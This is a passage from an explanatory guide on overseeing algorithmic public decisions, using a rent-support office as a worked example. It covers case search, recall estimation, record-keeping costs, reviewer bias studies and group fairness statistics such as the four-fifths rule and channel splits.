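| Applicant | Years at address | Permanent contract | Missed payments | Score | Distance from the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 2 | No | 1 | 49 | 0 |
| A | 4 | No | 1 | 53 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | No | 3 | 39 | 0.5 |
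| C | 2 | Yes | 1 | 59 | 1.0 |

Applicant A is nearest, followed by B, and C is twice as far away as B. If the tool instead measures differences by their points in the rent formula, A is 4 points away and B and C are both 10. Neither measure is the correct one. The first treats a contract as a large fact about a person's life, while the second counts only its points in the formula. A tool should therefore show which inputs it compares and how much each counts, and ideally let the overseer change the weights.

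The choice of inputs can also hide a problem. If the distance includes the applicant's district, the nearest cases will mostly come from the same district, so an overseer will not notice if the office treats another district better.

The most useful search result is often a similar case with the opposite outcome. For example, another applicant may have had exactly the same three inputs, but a caseworker overrode the refusal. The caseworker may have had a good reason, such as a letter from a doctor, or may not have recorded one. Either way, the overseer can ask that caseworker about the override.

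### Searching text by meaning

Some of what overseers look for exists only in free text. A keyword search for "domestic violence" would miss caseworkers' notes about tenants who fled violence if they say only "staying at the refuge", "left ex-partner in a hurry" or "moved for her own safety".

Search by meaning uses a model that converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The model is trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. The tool converts the overseer's query in the same way and ranks the notes by how close their embeddings are to the query's. All three notes should then appear near the top.

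This method ranks records rather than returning a set of matches, so someone has to decide where to stop reading. It may also rank a note high because it covers the same subject as the query, even if it doesn't match. For example, a search for violence at home may rank the note "no history of violence at home" high. An overseer can see why a record passed a filter, but nobody can readily explain why this method ranked one note 12th and another 340th.

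A slower method is to ask a language model a yes-or-no question about each record, such as whether the tenant moved to escape violence. The model can handle negation and conditions that span several sentences. This method costs more per record, and the model also makes mistakes, so a person has to check a sample of both its yes and its no answers.

This second method suits agents, whose transcripts can run to hundreds of steps with only one that matters. Docent, a 2025 tool from the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, lets a user describe a behaviour in ordinary words and has a language model search a collection of transcripts for it. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool, can scan transcripts by matching text patterns or by putting questions to a language model. Both tools came out of research on testing AI agents. A compliance officer could type the queries but would probably need a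 technician to load the transcripts and set up the scans.

### Estimating what a search missed

Search results can look thorough even when they leave out much of what the overseer wanted. *Precision* is the share of the results that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of all relevant records that the search finds. An overseer can work out precision by reading the results, but not recall, because it also depends on the relevant records that the search missed.

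Random sampling avoids this problem. Suppose the log has 10,000 records, and a search for refused tenants who fled violence returns 200. The overseer reads all 200 and finds 150 relevant, a precision of 75 percent. The overseer then draws 400 records at random from the 9,800 that the search did not return, reads them, and finds 4 more relevant ones.

> share of relevant records in the sample = 4 ÷ 400 = 1%
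>
> estimated number missed = 1% of 9,800 = 98
>
> estimated recall = 150 ÷ (150 + 98) ≈ 60%

So the search missed about two in every five. Anyone who reported 150 cases to the city council would have understated the problem badly.

An estimate based on only four records is imprecise. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 27 missed records to about 250, which puts recall between 38 and 85 percent. Even if the sample had contained no relevant records, the search could still have missed around 70. The overseer can narrow the range by reading a larger sample, though halving it takes roughly four times as many records. An easier first step is to reword the search using the four missed notes, run it again and then draw a fresh sample.

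The missed records may also differ from the ones the search found. If one caseworker writes notes in abbreviations that the search model handles badly, most of that caseworker's tenants will be missing, and any pattern in the 150 records found will reflect the other caseworkers' tenants. This especially affects comparisons between groups.

Sampling cannot correct for facts that nobody recorded. If a caseworker never asked why a tenant moved, a reviewer will mark the file as irrelevant, and the recall estimate will count it as correctly left out. The 60 percent figure covers only cases described in the log, which may be considerably fewer than the tenants who fled.

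### The cost of fuller records

Missing facts are a reason to record more. Chappidi and colleagues examined how recording more affects the organisations that do it. They build on Philip Agre's 1993 use of the word "capture" to mean reorganising work so that computers can track it. They call this *accountability capture* when the purpose is accountability. People change how they work to fit the record, which leads to further effects.

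A rent office might add a menu of reasons to its override button, with the options "new evidence", "data error" and "other". A caseworker who overrides a refusal because the tenant is plainly frightened of going home has to choose "other", and a year later the office's statistics contain a large category that nobody can interpret. Agre warned of this kind of loss when he wrote that the units a computer can track may oversimplify the activity.

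Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries, recruited through the online platform Prolific, who said they had experience working with or managing algorithmic systems. Of these, 87 percent said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 47 percent said it still kept some records by hand. Of the 58 who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive, and some described colleagues as more careful.

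Respondents also reported drawbacks to record-keeping. Forty-seven percent said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. Twenty-three respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described staff who altered information in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Others said colleagues had become less active or depressed. Sixteen percent said their organisation had to record things it would prefer not to.

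These figures come from one person's view of each workplace, and most respondents had five years' experience or less. The 23 reports of resistance show that it happens, but not how many employees resist or how many records they spoil. Respondents were also describing all kinds of record-keeping. Only 31 percent cited legal or regulatory compliance as a reason for it, compared with 74 percent who cited the system's performance.

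That last comparison suggests that much of the harm comes from how organisations use the records. A record of overrides does little harm to caseworkers while only overseers use it. Once a manager ranks staff by how often they disagree with the system, the safest course for a caseworker is to stop disagreeing or stop logging disagreements, and the office loses the data it most needed. Only 18 percent of respondents were concerned about reuse of the data.

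Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations restrict the use of such records for monitoring workers and check regularly that the categories still describe the work. A log that keeps every earlier version of a record would also reveal bulk changes made before an audit, but not entries that were false from the start. Cobbe and colleagues want a record of who opened the audit data, when and why, which would put the people who search it under some scrutiny too.

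Some fields remain difficult even with such rules. An analyst could use the time between opening a file and signing it off to check whether caseworkers read the files or merely click through them, but a manager could also use it to rank caseworkers by speed. The rent office could publish the figure for the office as a whole and keep it out of individual records, but then reviewers would not know which refusals were signed off in five seconds. That is probably acceptable in most offices, since a reviewer can often tell from the caseworker's notes whether anyone read the file.

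Decision records also put applicants' privacy at risk. A log that can show why the city refused someone also shows that they were behind with the rent, and perhaps that they were hiding from a former partner. Cobbe and colleagues point out that such records could interest the police or surveillance agencies, and could do harm if they leak. Chappidi and colleagues summarise three principles of data protection law that address these risks. Organisations should use records only for a stated purpose, collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete them when it has ended. The rent office might delete supporting documents once the time for appeals has passed and keep scores and outcomes for longer. The analyst could then still look for patterns, but nobody could check an individual refusal against the ledger.

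### Whether to store protected characteristics

Privacy and oversight conflict most over protected characteristics. The rent formula does not use ethnicity, but years at the current address could be a proxy for it if one ethnic group moves more often than others. The city needs a record of applicants' ethnicity to find out whether its refusals fall more heavily on one group, but with such a record, a leak or a hostile official could harm the people the check was meant to protect.

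Deleting data to protect people's privacy has already made it harder to assess whether a system was fair. Chappidi and colleagues cite the 2020 *Bridges* case, in which the Court of Appeal in London considered South Wales Police's use of face recognition. The system deleted the images of people it did not recognise.

EU data protection law treats ethnic origin, religion, health and some other attributes as "special categories" of data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. Sex and age are not among them, so the rent office can compare men with women under the ordinary rules. The Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act, which allows deployers of high-risk systems to process special category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original Act allowed only providers to do this, and the European Union says it extended the permission because a deployer's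 own actions can also cause bias. Article 4a already applies, unlike the logging duties, but it does not require deployers to carry out these checks.

The deployer may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse, replace names with codes or protect identities in a similar way, control and document access, and record why the processing was necessary. It may not share the data with other parties, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies had recommended in a joint opinion of January 2026 that such processing be kept strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

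Two of these conditions make oversight harder. The ban on sharing seems to prevent an outside auditor from receiving the individual data under this article, so the city would have to run the comparison itself and hand over the totals. Once the city has deleted the data, nobody can repeat the check or see whether a bias has returned unless the city collects the information again.

The alternatives all have drawbacks. Testing the formula with made-up applicants can show how it responds to different inputs, but not which real people the city refused. The city could ask a sample of applicants to volunteer their ethnicity, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. It could also estimate ethnicity from names and addresses, but this introduces errors and creates a sensitive guess about every applicant without their consent.

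For a deployer that makes thousands of decisions a year, a separate store is probably the best of these options. The city would ask for ethnicity on a detachable form, explain why, and keep the answers under a case code where neither the model nor the caseworkers can access them. An analyst would run the comparison and see only totals for each group. When the city deleted the individual answers, it would keep the totals, the group sizes and the method, so that a later reviewer could at least follow what it did. It should leave very small groups out of the published totals, because a line reporting two refusals among three applicants of one faith would identify all three to anyone who knows the neighbourhood.

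## Reviewing one decision

A caseworker opens the file of the refused rent-support applicant and has to say whether the city decided the case correctly. That breaks down into four questions:

1. Were the facts right?
2. Did the system follow its rule?
3. Was the rule a proper one?
4. Did this case call for an exception?

The caseworker checks the inputs against their sources. Here the landlord's ledger shows that the rent arrived on time, so somebody recorded the missed payment in error. The corrected score of 54 is still too low for approval, but the correction could matter if the tenant gets a permanent contract next month and applies again. The file would then score 64, compared with 59 without the correction.

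The system followed its rule, since the formula gives the recorded score of 49 on the recorded inputs. If a model is too complex to work out by hand, the reviewer needs a *replay*, re-running the system on the recorded inputs to check whether it returns the recorded output. If a replay returned 52, the reviewer would look for a software fault or a wrong version number, and the clerk would not be at fault.

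Whether the rule is proper depends little on this tenant's circumstances. Ten years at one address earn 20 points, twice as many as a permanent contract. The city may have had a good reason for this weighting, or it may have copied it from an older scheme. A caseworker can raise the issue but usually can't settle it, because the evidence is in the records about the system and in other applicants' results.

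Now suppose the tenant moved two years ago to escape a violent partner, after six years at the previous address. If all eight years counted, the corrected score would be 66. The facts and the calculation are right, and the rule may be sensible for most people, but the caseworker has a good argument for an exception. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes how officials in this position have to treat everyone alike by following rules but also respond to individual circumstances, with no formula for balancing the two. If a caseworker grants this exception every week, the rule itself is at fault. Green argues that when an algorithm leaves out something that must count, the agency should change the algorithm or stop using it.

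A review form with a single box for "decision correct" would hide all of this. One reviewer might tick the box because the arithmetic is right, while another might leave it blank because of a problem in the ledger. The city would not learn whether to correct an entry, repair the software, rewrite the rule or override one refusal.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Most decisions a reviewer opens are right, and the evidence in a file is often inconclusive. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse the search for errors with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made on uncertain evidence. Reporting an error in a wrong decision is a *hit*, accepting a wrong decision is a *miss*, and reporting an error in a right decision is a *false alarm*.

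Langer and colleagues separate two things that affect these results. *Sensitivity* is how well a reviewer can detect errors. *Response bias* is how readily the reviewer reports an error, given the evidence they see. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, calculate both from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

> sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
>
> criterion c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

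Z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A reviewer with a higher criterion requires more evidence before reporting an error.

Take 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong, and three imaginary reviewers:

| Reviewer | Errors caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Sensitivity | Criterion | Decisions judged correctly |
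|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports readily | 16 | 98 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Reports reluctantly | 10 | 17 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 97% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined | 98% |

The reviewers who report most and least readily are equally good at telling wrong decisions from right ones. They differ only in how much evidence they want before reporting. The reviewer who accepts every decision has the highest accuracy but catches no errors, so an office that ranked reviewers by accuracy would reward the wrong person. How much evidence the rent office should require depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. After a false alarm, a colleague has to check the file again, while a miss can leave a tenant without support.

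Counting hits and misses requires a standard for what is wrong. The ledger shows whether a payment was missed, but Langer and colleagues point out that somebody must first choose a standard for unfairness. Two caseworkers who disagree about the tenant who fled may have noticed the same things in the file but differ on what deserves an exception.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew it, the average student missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells. Miss rates fell and false alarms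 rose as cancerous cells became more common.

Adding reviewers did not help. Epping and colleagues drew seven judgements for each image and took the majority answer, and at 10 percent prevalence the majority missed more cancerous cells than the average individual did. The reason is arithmetic. If each of three reviewers independently catches an error with probability *p*, a majority catches it with this probability:

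> p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At *p* = 0.489, the students' average, that comes to 0.484. Majority voting improves on a single reviewer only when *p* is above one half, and below that, extra votes make the result worse. An office that worries about missed errors would do better to recheck every file in which any reviewer reports an error, and accept more false alarms.

Epping and colleagues also tried a remedy on a commercial platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20 percent of the images that needed labels. The stream also included images with known answers, and labellers learned after each of these whether they had been right. When half of these feedback images were cancerous, instead of 20 percent, labellers missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest of the stream. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

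A rent office could copy this by giving reviewers practice files, half with a planted error, and telling them after each file what they had missed. Reading a tenancy file is slower and more varied than glancing at a cell, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Caseworkers probably need the feedback more, though, because they seldom hear about the errors they miss in real work.

### Judging before or after seeing the system's answer

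Reviewers usually see the system's answer before they form their own. That answer can act as an *anchor*, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece that tested whether the supposed source of a mark affects how far people correct it. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The correct mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, which teachers could work out from a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half read that an AI system had.

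When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who believed it came from AI. Goulas and colleagues' regression puts the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22 percent, which is larger than the difference between those averages. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. For the rent office, this suggests that a score that is too low is more likely to survive review if it comes from a computer. Every teacher saw a 5, so the comparison doesn't show how much the number itself influenced them.

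Benk and Miller did include people who saw no AI answer. Their 290 online participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. Those who saw a recommendation, which was right 70 percent of the time, needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than those working without AI. Participants who could explore the evidence but received no recommendation needed about as much evidence as those without AI. They spent 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so an employer who measured only accuracy would have missed the change in how much evidence people required.

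An obvious remedy is to withhold the system's answer until the reviewer has given their own. Green cites earlier experiments in which this improved joint decisions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested it on 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students and got a different result. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They were told that its makers had measured its accuracy at 96 percent, but its actual accuracy fell from 90 percent in the first ten recordings to 60, then 50, then 0. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

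Physicians' final answers fell from 81 percent correct in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not protect them from this decline. Physicians who did so got 52 percent right in the last block, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65 percent. Only 12.5 percent of participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. The last block's figures are harder to interpret because the experimenters had also mismatched sound and picture in it. Real systems also rarely fail so fast or so completely.

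The harm came when physicians revised good answers to match a failing system; their first answers did not get significantly worse. This suggests storing the independent judgement and, if it conflicts with the system's answer, sending the case to a second person instead of inviting the first to change their mind. Schlicker and colleagues did not test this arrangement. It would take a lot of time, since every file needs a full assessment.

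The rent office could check the facts of a case with less work. A reviewer who has not seen the recorded inputs would count the missed payments in the ledger, and software would compare that count with the record. The reviewer would see the score only after this comparison.

### Call workers who saw wrong scores

Evidence from real decisions is scarcer because it would be unethical to deliberately show false scores to people deciding about real families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a software fault that did this by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score between 1 and 20, calculated from county records. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the screen displayed "mandatory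 screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case. The fault made some database queries return 0 instead of the true value, so the model calculated scores from incorrect data, but the workers could still look up the correct data.

De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 referrals. Workers did not investigate 34 percent of the cases displayed as mandatory, and 43 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they could recognise wrong labels, but not very well.

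The workers did better with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the others. The county then provided services to more than half of the under-scored families it investigated, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range. The workers had apparently picked out families who needed help.

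They may have done so without suspecting that the score was wrong. An alarming call or a long history in the county's records was reason enough to investigate. This is still useful protection, but a worker who compensates for a bad score does not alert anyone to the fault that caused it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues credit several features of the hotline: workers heard the call, could search the original records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the score existed. They could not vary these features, so they don't know which mattered. They also ask whether workers hired later would do as well. The tool did not display its inputs. If it had, the workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

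### The argument that review fails

Green is much more pessimistic about human oversight. Of the 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms that Green surveys, 20 restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasize human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, and that they do harm by letting agencies adopt faulty systems and blame front-line staff when things go wrong.

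Much of Green's evidence comes from policing and the courts. Police in London judged three times as many live face recognition matches to be correct as actually were. In American courts, human review added errors. Judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same risk score. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study as counterevidence but gives more weight to the many studies that found the opposite.

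Defenders of review can answer that these people lacked the conditions to review well. Faas and colleagues adopt four requirements for an effective overseer: power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Gaube and colleagues add practical obstacles, such as productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. In most offices, the main conditions are enough time, authority and training.

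More time should help a caseworker who currently has no chance to open the ledger. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking time pressure to over-reliance on automated advice. But the physicians could replay each heart sound as often as they liked, and many still accepted wrong answers.

Reviewers can protect people only if they have the authority to change a refusal or have it changed. The American judges had plenty of authority but, on Green's evidence, often used it badly.

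Training has a mixed record. Green cites studies in which it reduced people's deference to automation but did not eliminate it. In a newer experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, simply telling people that the AI can be wrong made them less likely to pick up its biases. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who knew more about the task were better at telling the two kinds of case apart, but did not demand more or less evidence than others. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, which is a rather strong conclusion to draw from lay participants doing word puzzles.

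Green's best argument applies even when reviewers have good working conditions. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask people to judge the predictions, which is harder than making them. This is persuasive when the system forecasts something, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date, because nobody can look up the answer. It is much weaker when the reviewer can, as with a missed payment. But the teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study only partly corrected harsh marks even with the right answer in front of them, so the office can't assume that giving reviewers the ledger is enough.

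On balance, review seems worth having for factual errors and exceptions, but it seems a poor reason to deploy a system that would be unacceptable without it. Green proposes that agencies first produce evidence that their form of oversight works and then obtain public approval. Langer, Lazar and Baum note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are simple but may not work, while testing people in each setting takes a lot of resources. A rent office could manage a small test by giving its reviewers 100 practice files with 10 known errors and counting the errors they catch and the false alarms they raise. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible benchmarks for such a test: people and the system together do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than people without the system.

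### Choosing the cases to review

No office can review every decision thoroughly, so someone has to choose. The usual routes are complaints, flags and random draws.

Complaints bring in cases where somebody has reason to think the decision was wrong, often with facts the office lacked. They don't bring in wrongful approvals, because nobody complains about those. Green also points out that the right to ask for human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack both the means and the knowledge to use it. Tenants who fled violence, for example, may have more urgent things to do than appeal.

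A flag is a mark that software puts on a case that meets some condition, such as a score within five points of the threshold or a conflict between the ledger and the recorded inputs. An office can also rank cases by the results of what-if tests. Flags direct reviewers to errors that somebody expected. They don't catch an error that produces an ordinary-looking score, and reviewers may relax when they see no flag. Green calls this an omission error, a failure to act because the system gave no alert.

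A random draw reaches cases that nobody suspected, and it is the only one of these routes that lets the office estimate how often its decisions are wrong. Its drawback is that most of the files will be fine. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, the chance that a random 50 contains at least one error is:

> 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

More than a third of such 50-file samples contain no error. A reviewer who catches half of all errors has only about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one in a sample, and would need to read 299 files to have a 95 percent chance. A reviewer who catches every error would need to read 149.

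Finding no errors in a sample is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is low. If almost 6 percent of decisions were wrong, a perfect reviewer checking 50 random files would still find no errors one time in twenty.

Most offices should use all three routes and record which one brought each case in. People with good grounds are more likely to complain, so if reviewers uphold 30 of 100 complaints, it doesn't follow that 30 percent of all refusals were wrong. Mixing those 100 files with a random sample would bias the office's only estimate of how often refusals are wrong.

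### From one case to a pattern

Reviewing one decision can't confirm a suspicion that an office treats one district worse than another. Suppose a reviewer finds that the city wrongly refused a tenant in the north district, where many recent immigrants live, and that the caseworker had written a dismissive note. If each district has 1,000 refusals and 20 in the north are wrong, the south might have 5 wrong refusals, or 20, or 60, and the tenant's file would be the same in each case.

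From a single file, a reviewer can establish that an error happened and that this tenant deserves a new decision. If the cause lies in the formula, the reviewer also knows that the problem will recur, because anyone with the same inputs gets the same score. The reviewer would need to see other cases to learn how many people it affects and whether they mostly belong to one group.

Conversely, every file can look acceptable when the totals do not. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example from Langer and colleagues in which ten women and ten men apply for a job and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 percent of the men's, which could fall below a fairness minimum set by the system's provider, although inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer could read all 13 rejections one at a time and find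 a plausible reason for each.

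## Reviewing many decisions together

Suppose the rent office decided 1,000 applications last year, 600 from group P and 400 from group Q. P and Q could be men and women, or two ethnic groups. The office approved 360 applications from P and 180 from Q, approval rates of 60 and 45 percent. Finding out what caused the gap, and whether it is unfair, takes several more steps.

### The main summaries

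An analyst can calculate most of the usual summaries directly from the decision log, but calculating error rates also requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

| Summary | Calculation | Does it need a known correct outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A group's approvals ÷ its applications | No |
| Impact ratio | A group's approval rate ÷ the approval rate of the most favoured group | No |
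| Wrongful refusal rate | Qualified people refused ÷ all qualified people | Yes |
| Wrongful approval rate | Unqualified people approved ÷ all unqualified people | Yes |
| Override rate | System outputs that a caseworker changed ÷ all system outputs | No, except to judge whether the overrides were right |
| Change over time | Any of these rates, month by month | Only for the error rates |

The same gap in approval rates can have very different causes. If 60 percent of P's applicants and 45 percent of Q's met the legal conditions for support, an office that made no mistakes would produce these figures. If 60 percent of both groups met the conditions, the office may have wrongly refused one in four of Q's qualified applicants. To find out which is true, someone has to establish the correct outcome for at least a random sample of cases from each group.

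Error rates also depend on what the analyst divides by. Say 400 of P's applicants qualified and 200 of Q's, and the office's only mistakes were to refuse 40 qualified people in P and 20 in Q. It wrongly refused 10 percent of the qualified people in each group, but 17 percent of P's refusals were wrong, compared with 9 percent of Q's. A qualified applicant would care about the first measure, while an overseer deciding whose refusals to recheck would care about the share of refusals that were wrong. When groups qualify at different rates, a system that makes mistakes usually can't equalise both measures, so anyone who calls it fair should say which measure they mean.

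Override rates are hard to interpret. If caseworkers overturn 10 percent of the system's refusals in group P and 5 percent in group Q, the system may make more mistakes about P, or caseworkers may give P's applicants more benefit of the doubt. To distinguish these explanations, the analyst would have to read some refusals from each group, including ones that caseworkers did not overturn.

A change over time can also have several possible causes. Approvals might fall in April because of a new clerk, a new threshold or a different mix of applicants. Marking the dates of staff and system changes on the chart narrows down the possible causes.

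### The four-fifths rule

Group Q's impact ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. Under the *four-fifths rule*, from employee selection guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a warning sign. The city would have had to approve 12 more of Q's applications to reach 0.8.

The rule is a rough guide for deciding what to investigate, because discrimination can be absent at a ratio of 0.75 and present at 0.85.

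The result can also depend on which outcome the analyst counts. If a bank approves 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, well above the threshold. But the refusal rates are 2 and 10 percent, so people in the second group are five times as likely to be refused a loan. An overseer should look at the refusals and the difference in percentage points as well as the ratio.

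### Chance and group size

The difference between P and Q is 15 percentage points. A standard calculation estimates how far chance could have moved it:

> standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 600 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 400) ≈ 3.2 points
>
> 95% interval = 15 ± 1.96 × 3.2 ≈ 9 to 21 points

If analysts calculated such an interval for many separate sets of applicants, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true gap. The log covers every application, so the 15 points are last year's actual gap. The interval helps analysts judge whether the office's way of deciding would also produce a gap with other applicants. It very probably would, since the whole interval lies well above zero.

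In a smaller office with a tenth of the cases, 36 of P's 60 applicants and 18 of Q's 40 got support. The rates, the difference and the impact ratio are the same as before, but the interval now runs from about −5 to 35 points, so the office might favour P heavily or Q slightly.

The four-fifths rule does not account for this. If both groups had the same 54 percent chance of approval, the smaller office would still show a ratio below 0.8 for one group or the other in roughly one year out of four, while the larger office almost never would. A national agency, on the other hand, could approve 60 percent of 100,000 people in one group and 50 percent of 100,000 in another. The ratio would be 0.83, which is above 0.8, but chance could hardly explain a difference of 10,000 approvals.

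Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes both mistakes as common when auditors compare a single number with a fixed threshold. The false alarms come mostly from small groups, which auditors create whenever they combine characteristics such as sex, ethnicity and age. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and also report the smallest gap detectable in the data. The true gap would have to be about 28 points at the smaller rent office, and about 9 points at the larger one, to have an 80 percent chance of showing up as statistically significant. A small office that reports "no significant difference" may therefore still have a large gap.

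### Splitting the cases by channel

People can apply for rent support online or at the office, and the analyst decides to look at the two channels separately:

| Channel | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 288 of 400 approved (72%) | 72 of 100 approved (72%) |
| At the office | 72 of 200 approved (36%) | 108 of 300 approved (36%) |
| Both | 360 of 600 approved (60%) | 180 of 400 approved (45%) |

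Within each channel, the two groups have the same approval rate. The whole gap arises because two-thirds of P's applicants apply online, while three-quarters of Q's apply at the office. If Q's applicants had used the channels in the same proportions as P's, and each channel's approval rate had stayed the same, 60 percent of them would have received support.

The equality within each channel is also uncertain. The 95 percent intervals extend about 10 points either way for online applications and 9 points for office applications, so either channel could have a real gap of several points.

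Whether the result is fair depends on why the office approves only 36 percent of the people who apply in person. These applicants may have missed more payments. Or the online form may reject an application without a contract attached, while the clerk at the counter accepts it and enters "no contract". In that case the city is refusing people because of its own paperwork failure, and most of those people belong to Q. The analyst would also want to know why Q's applicants apply in person. They may prefer to, or the online form may exist in only one language.

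European law makes a similar distinction. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), a neutral practice that disproportionately disadvantages a protected group is indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Splitting the cases by channel identifies the practice that the city would have to justify, but doesn't supply the justification.

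Any gap can disappear, depending on what the analyst splits the results by. If the analyst compares only people who match on years at an address, contract and missed payments, P and Q will have identical results unless a caseworker intervened, however unfair the formula is. Identical results would show that the city applied its formula consistently, but not that years at an address should count.

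Splitting approval rates by application channel can also reveal a gap that doesn't appear in the totals. Suppose 80 percent of group P's online applications and 40 percent of its office applications are approved, compared with 70 percent and 30 percent for group Q. If a quarter of P's applicants and half of Q's apply online, both groups have an overall approval rate of 50 percent, even though Q's rate is lower in each channel.

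### Testing many groups at once

An analyst who finds nothing between P and Q may go on to compare districts, age bands and family types. If the analyst makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

> 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The number of comparisons grows quickly as characteristics are combined. The Dutch student-grant data that Holstege and colleagues examined can be divided into 160 groups by education, age and distance from the parents' home. Testing every group this way would produce about eight false alarms on average, even if the system treated everyone alike.

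One safeguard, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each gap must be significant at the 0.25 percent level instead of the 5 percent level. The gap between P and Q in 1,000 cases is large enough to pass, but a smaller real gap might not be, so the correction reduces false alarms but misses more real gaps.

Another safeguard is to look for patterns in one part of the data and test them on the rest. Holstege and colleagues use both safeguards, searching 80 percent of the cases and testing on the other 20 percent. A rent office could search last year's decisions for patterns and test them on this year's, provided it keeps a list of everything it tried. If an analyst makes 20 attempts and reports only the most striking result, readers can't judge that result.

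### Outcomes nobody observed

A lender knows the default rate only among the people it approved. Suppose a bank refuses 500 applicants. If 10 percent of them would have defaulted, the bank turned away 450 people who would have repaid. If 60 percent would have defaulted, it turned away 200. The decision log looks the same in both cases, so an error rate based only on approved loans can't show whether the bank is too strict with one group.

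Inspections create the reverse problem, because an agency finds wrongdoing only among the people it checks. Suppose 5 percent of people in each of two equally large groups break a rule. An agency that checks 600 people in the first group and 100 in the second will find about 30 offenders in the first and 5 in the second. Offending will then look six times as common in the first group, and a model trained on the agency's records would send inspectors back to that group.

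Dividing the number of offenders found by the number of checks corrects the comparison in this example, since inspectors found offenders in 5 percent of checks in both groups. The correction fails if the agency chooses whom to check differently in each group, for instance by visiting almost anyone in one group but only strong suspects in the other. To compare the groups properly, the agency has to check some people at random.

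### Missing and guessed group labels

Many deployers do not store the group labels needed to compare P and Q. If applicants can leave the question about their group blank, the analyst should report a separate approval rate for those who do.

Guessing the labels from names or addresses can hide a real gap. Suppose the guess is wrong for a random 20 percent of each group. The analyst then labels 560 people as P, of whom 324 got support, and 440 as Q, of whom 216 did. The approval rates become 58 and 49 percent, and the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.85, above the four-fifths line, even though the city's decisions are the same. Errors that are not random can also exaggerate a gap.

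### People an average leaves out

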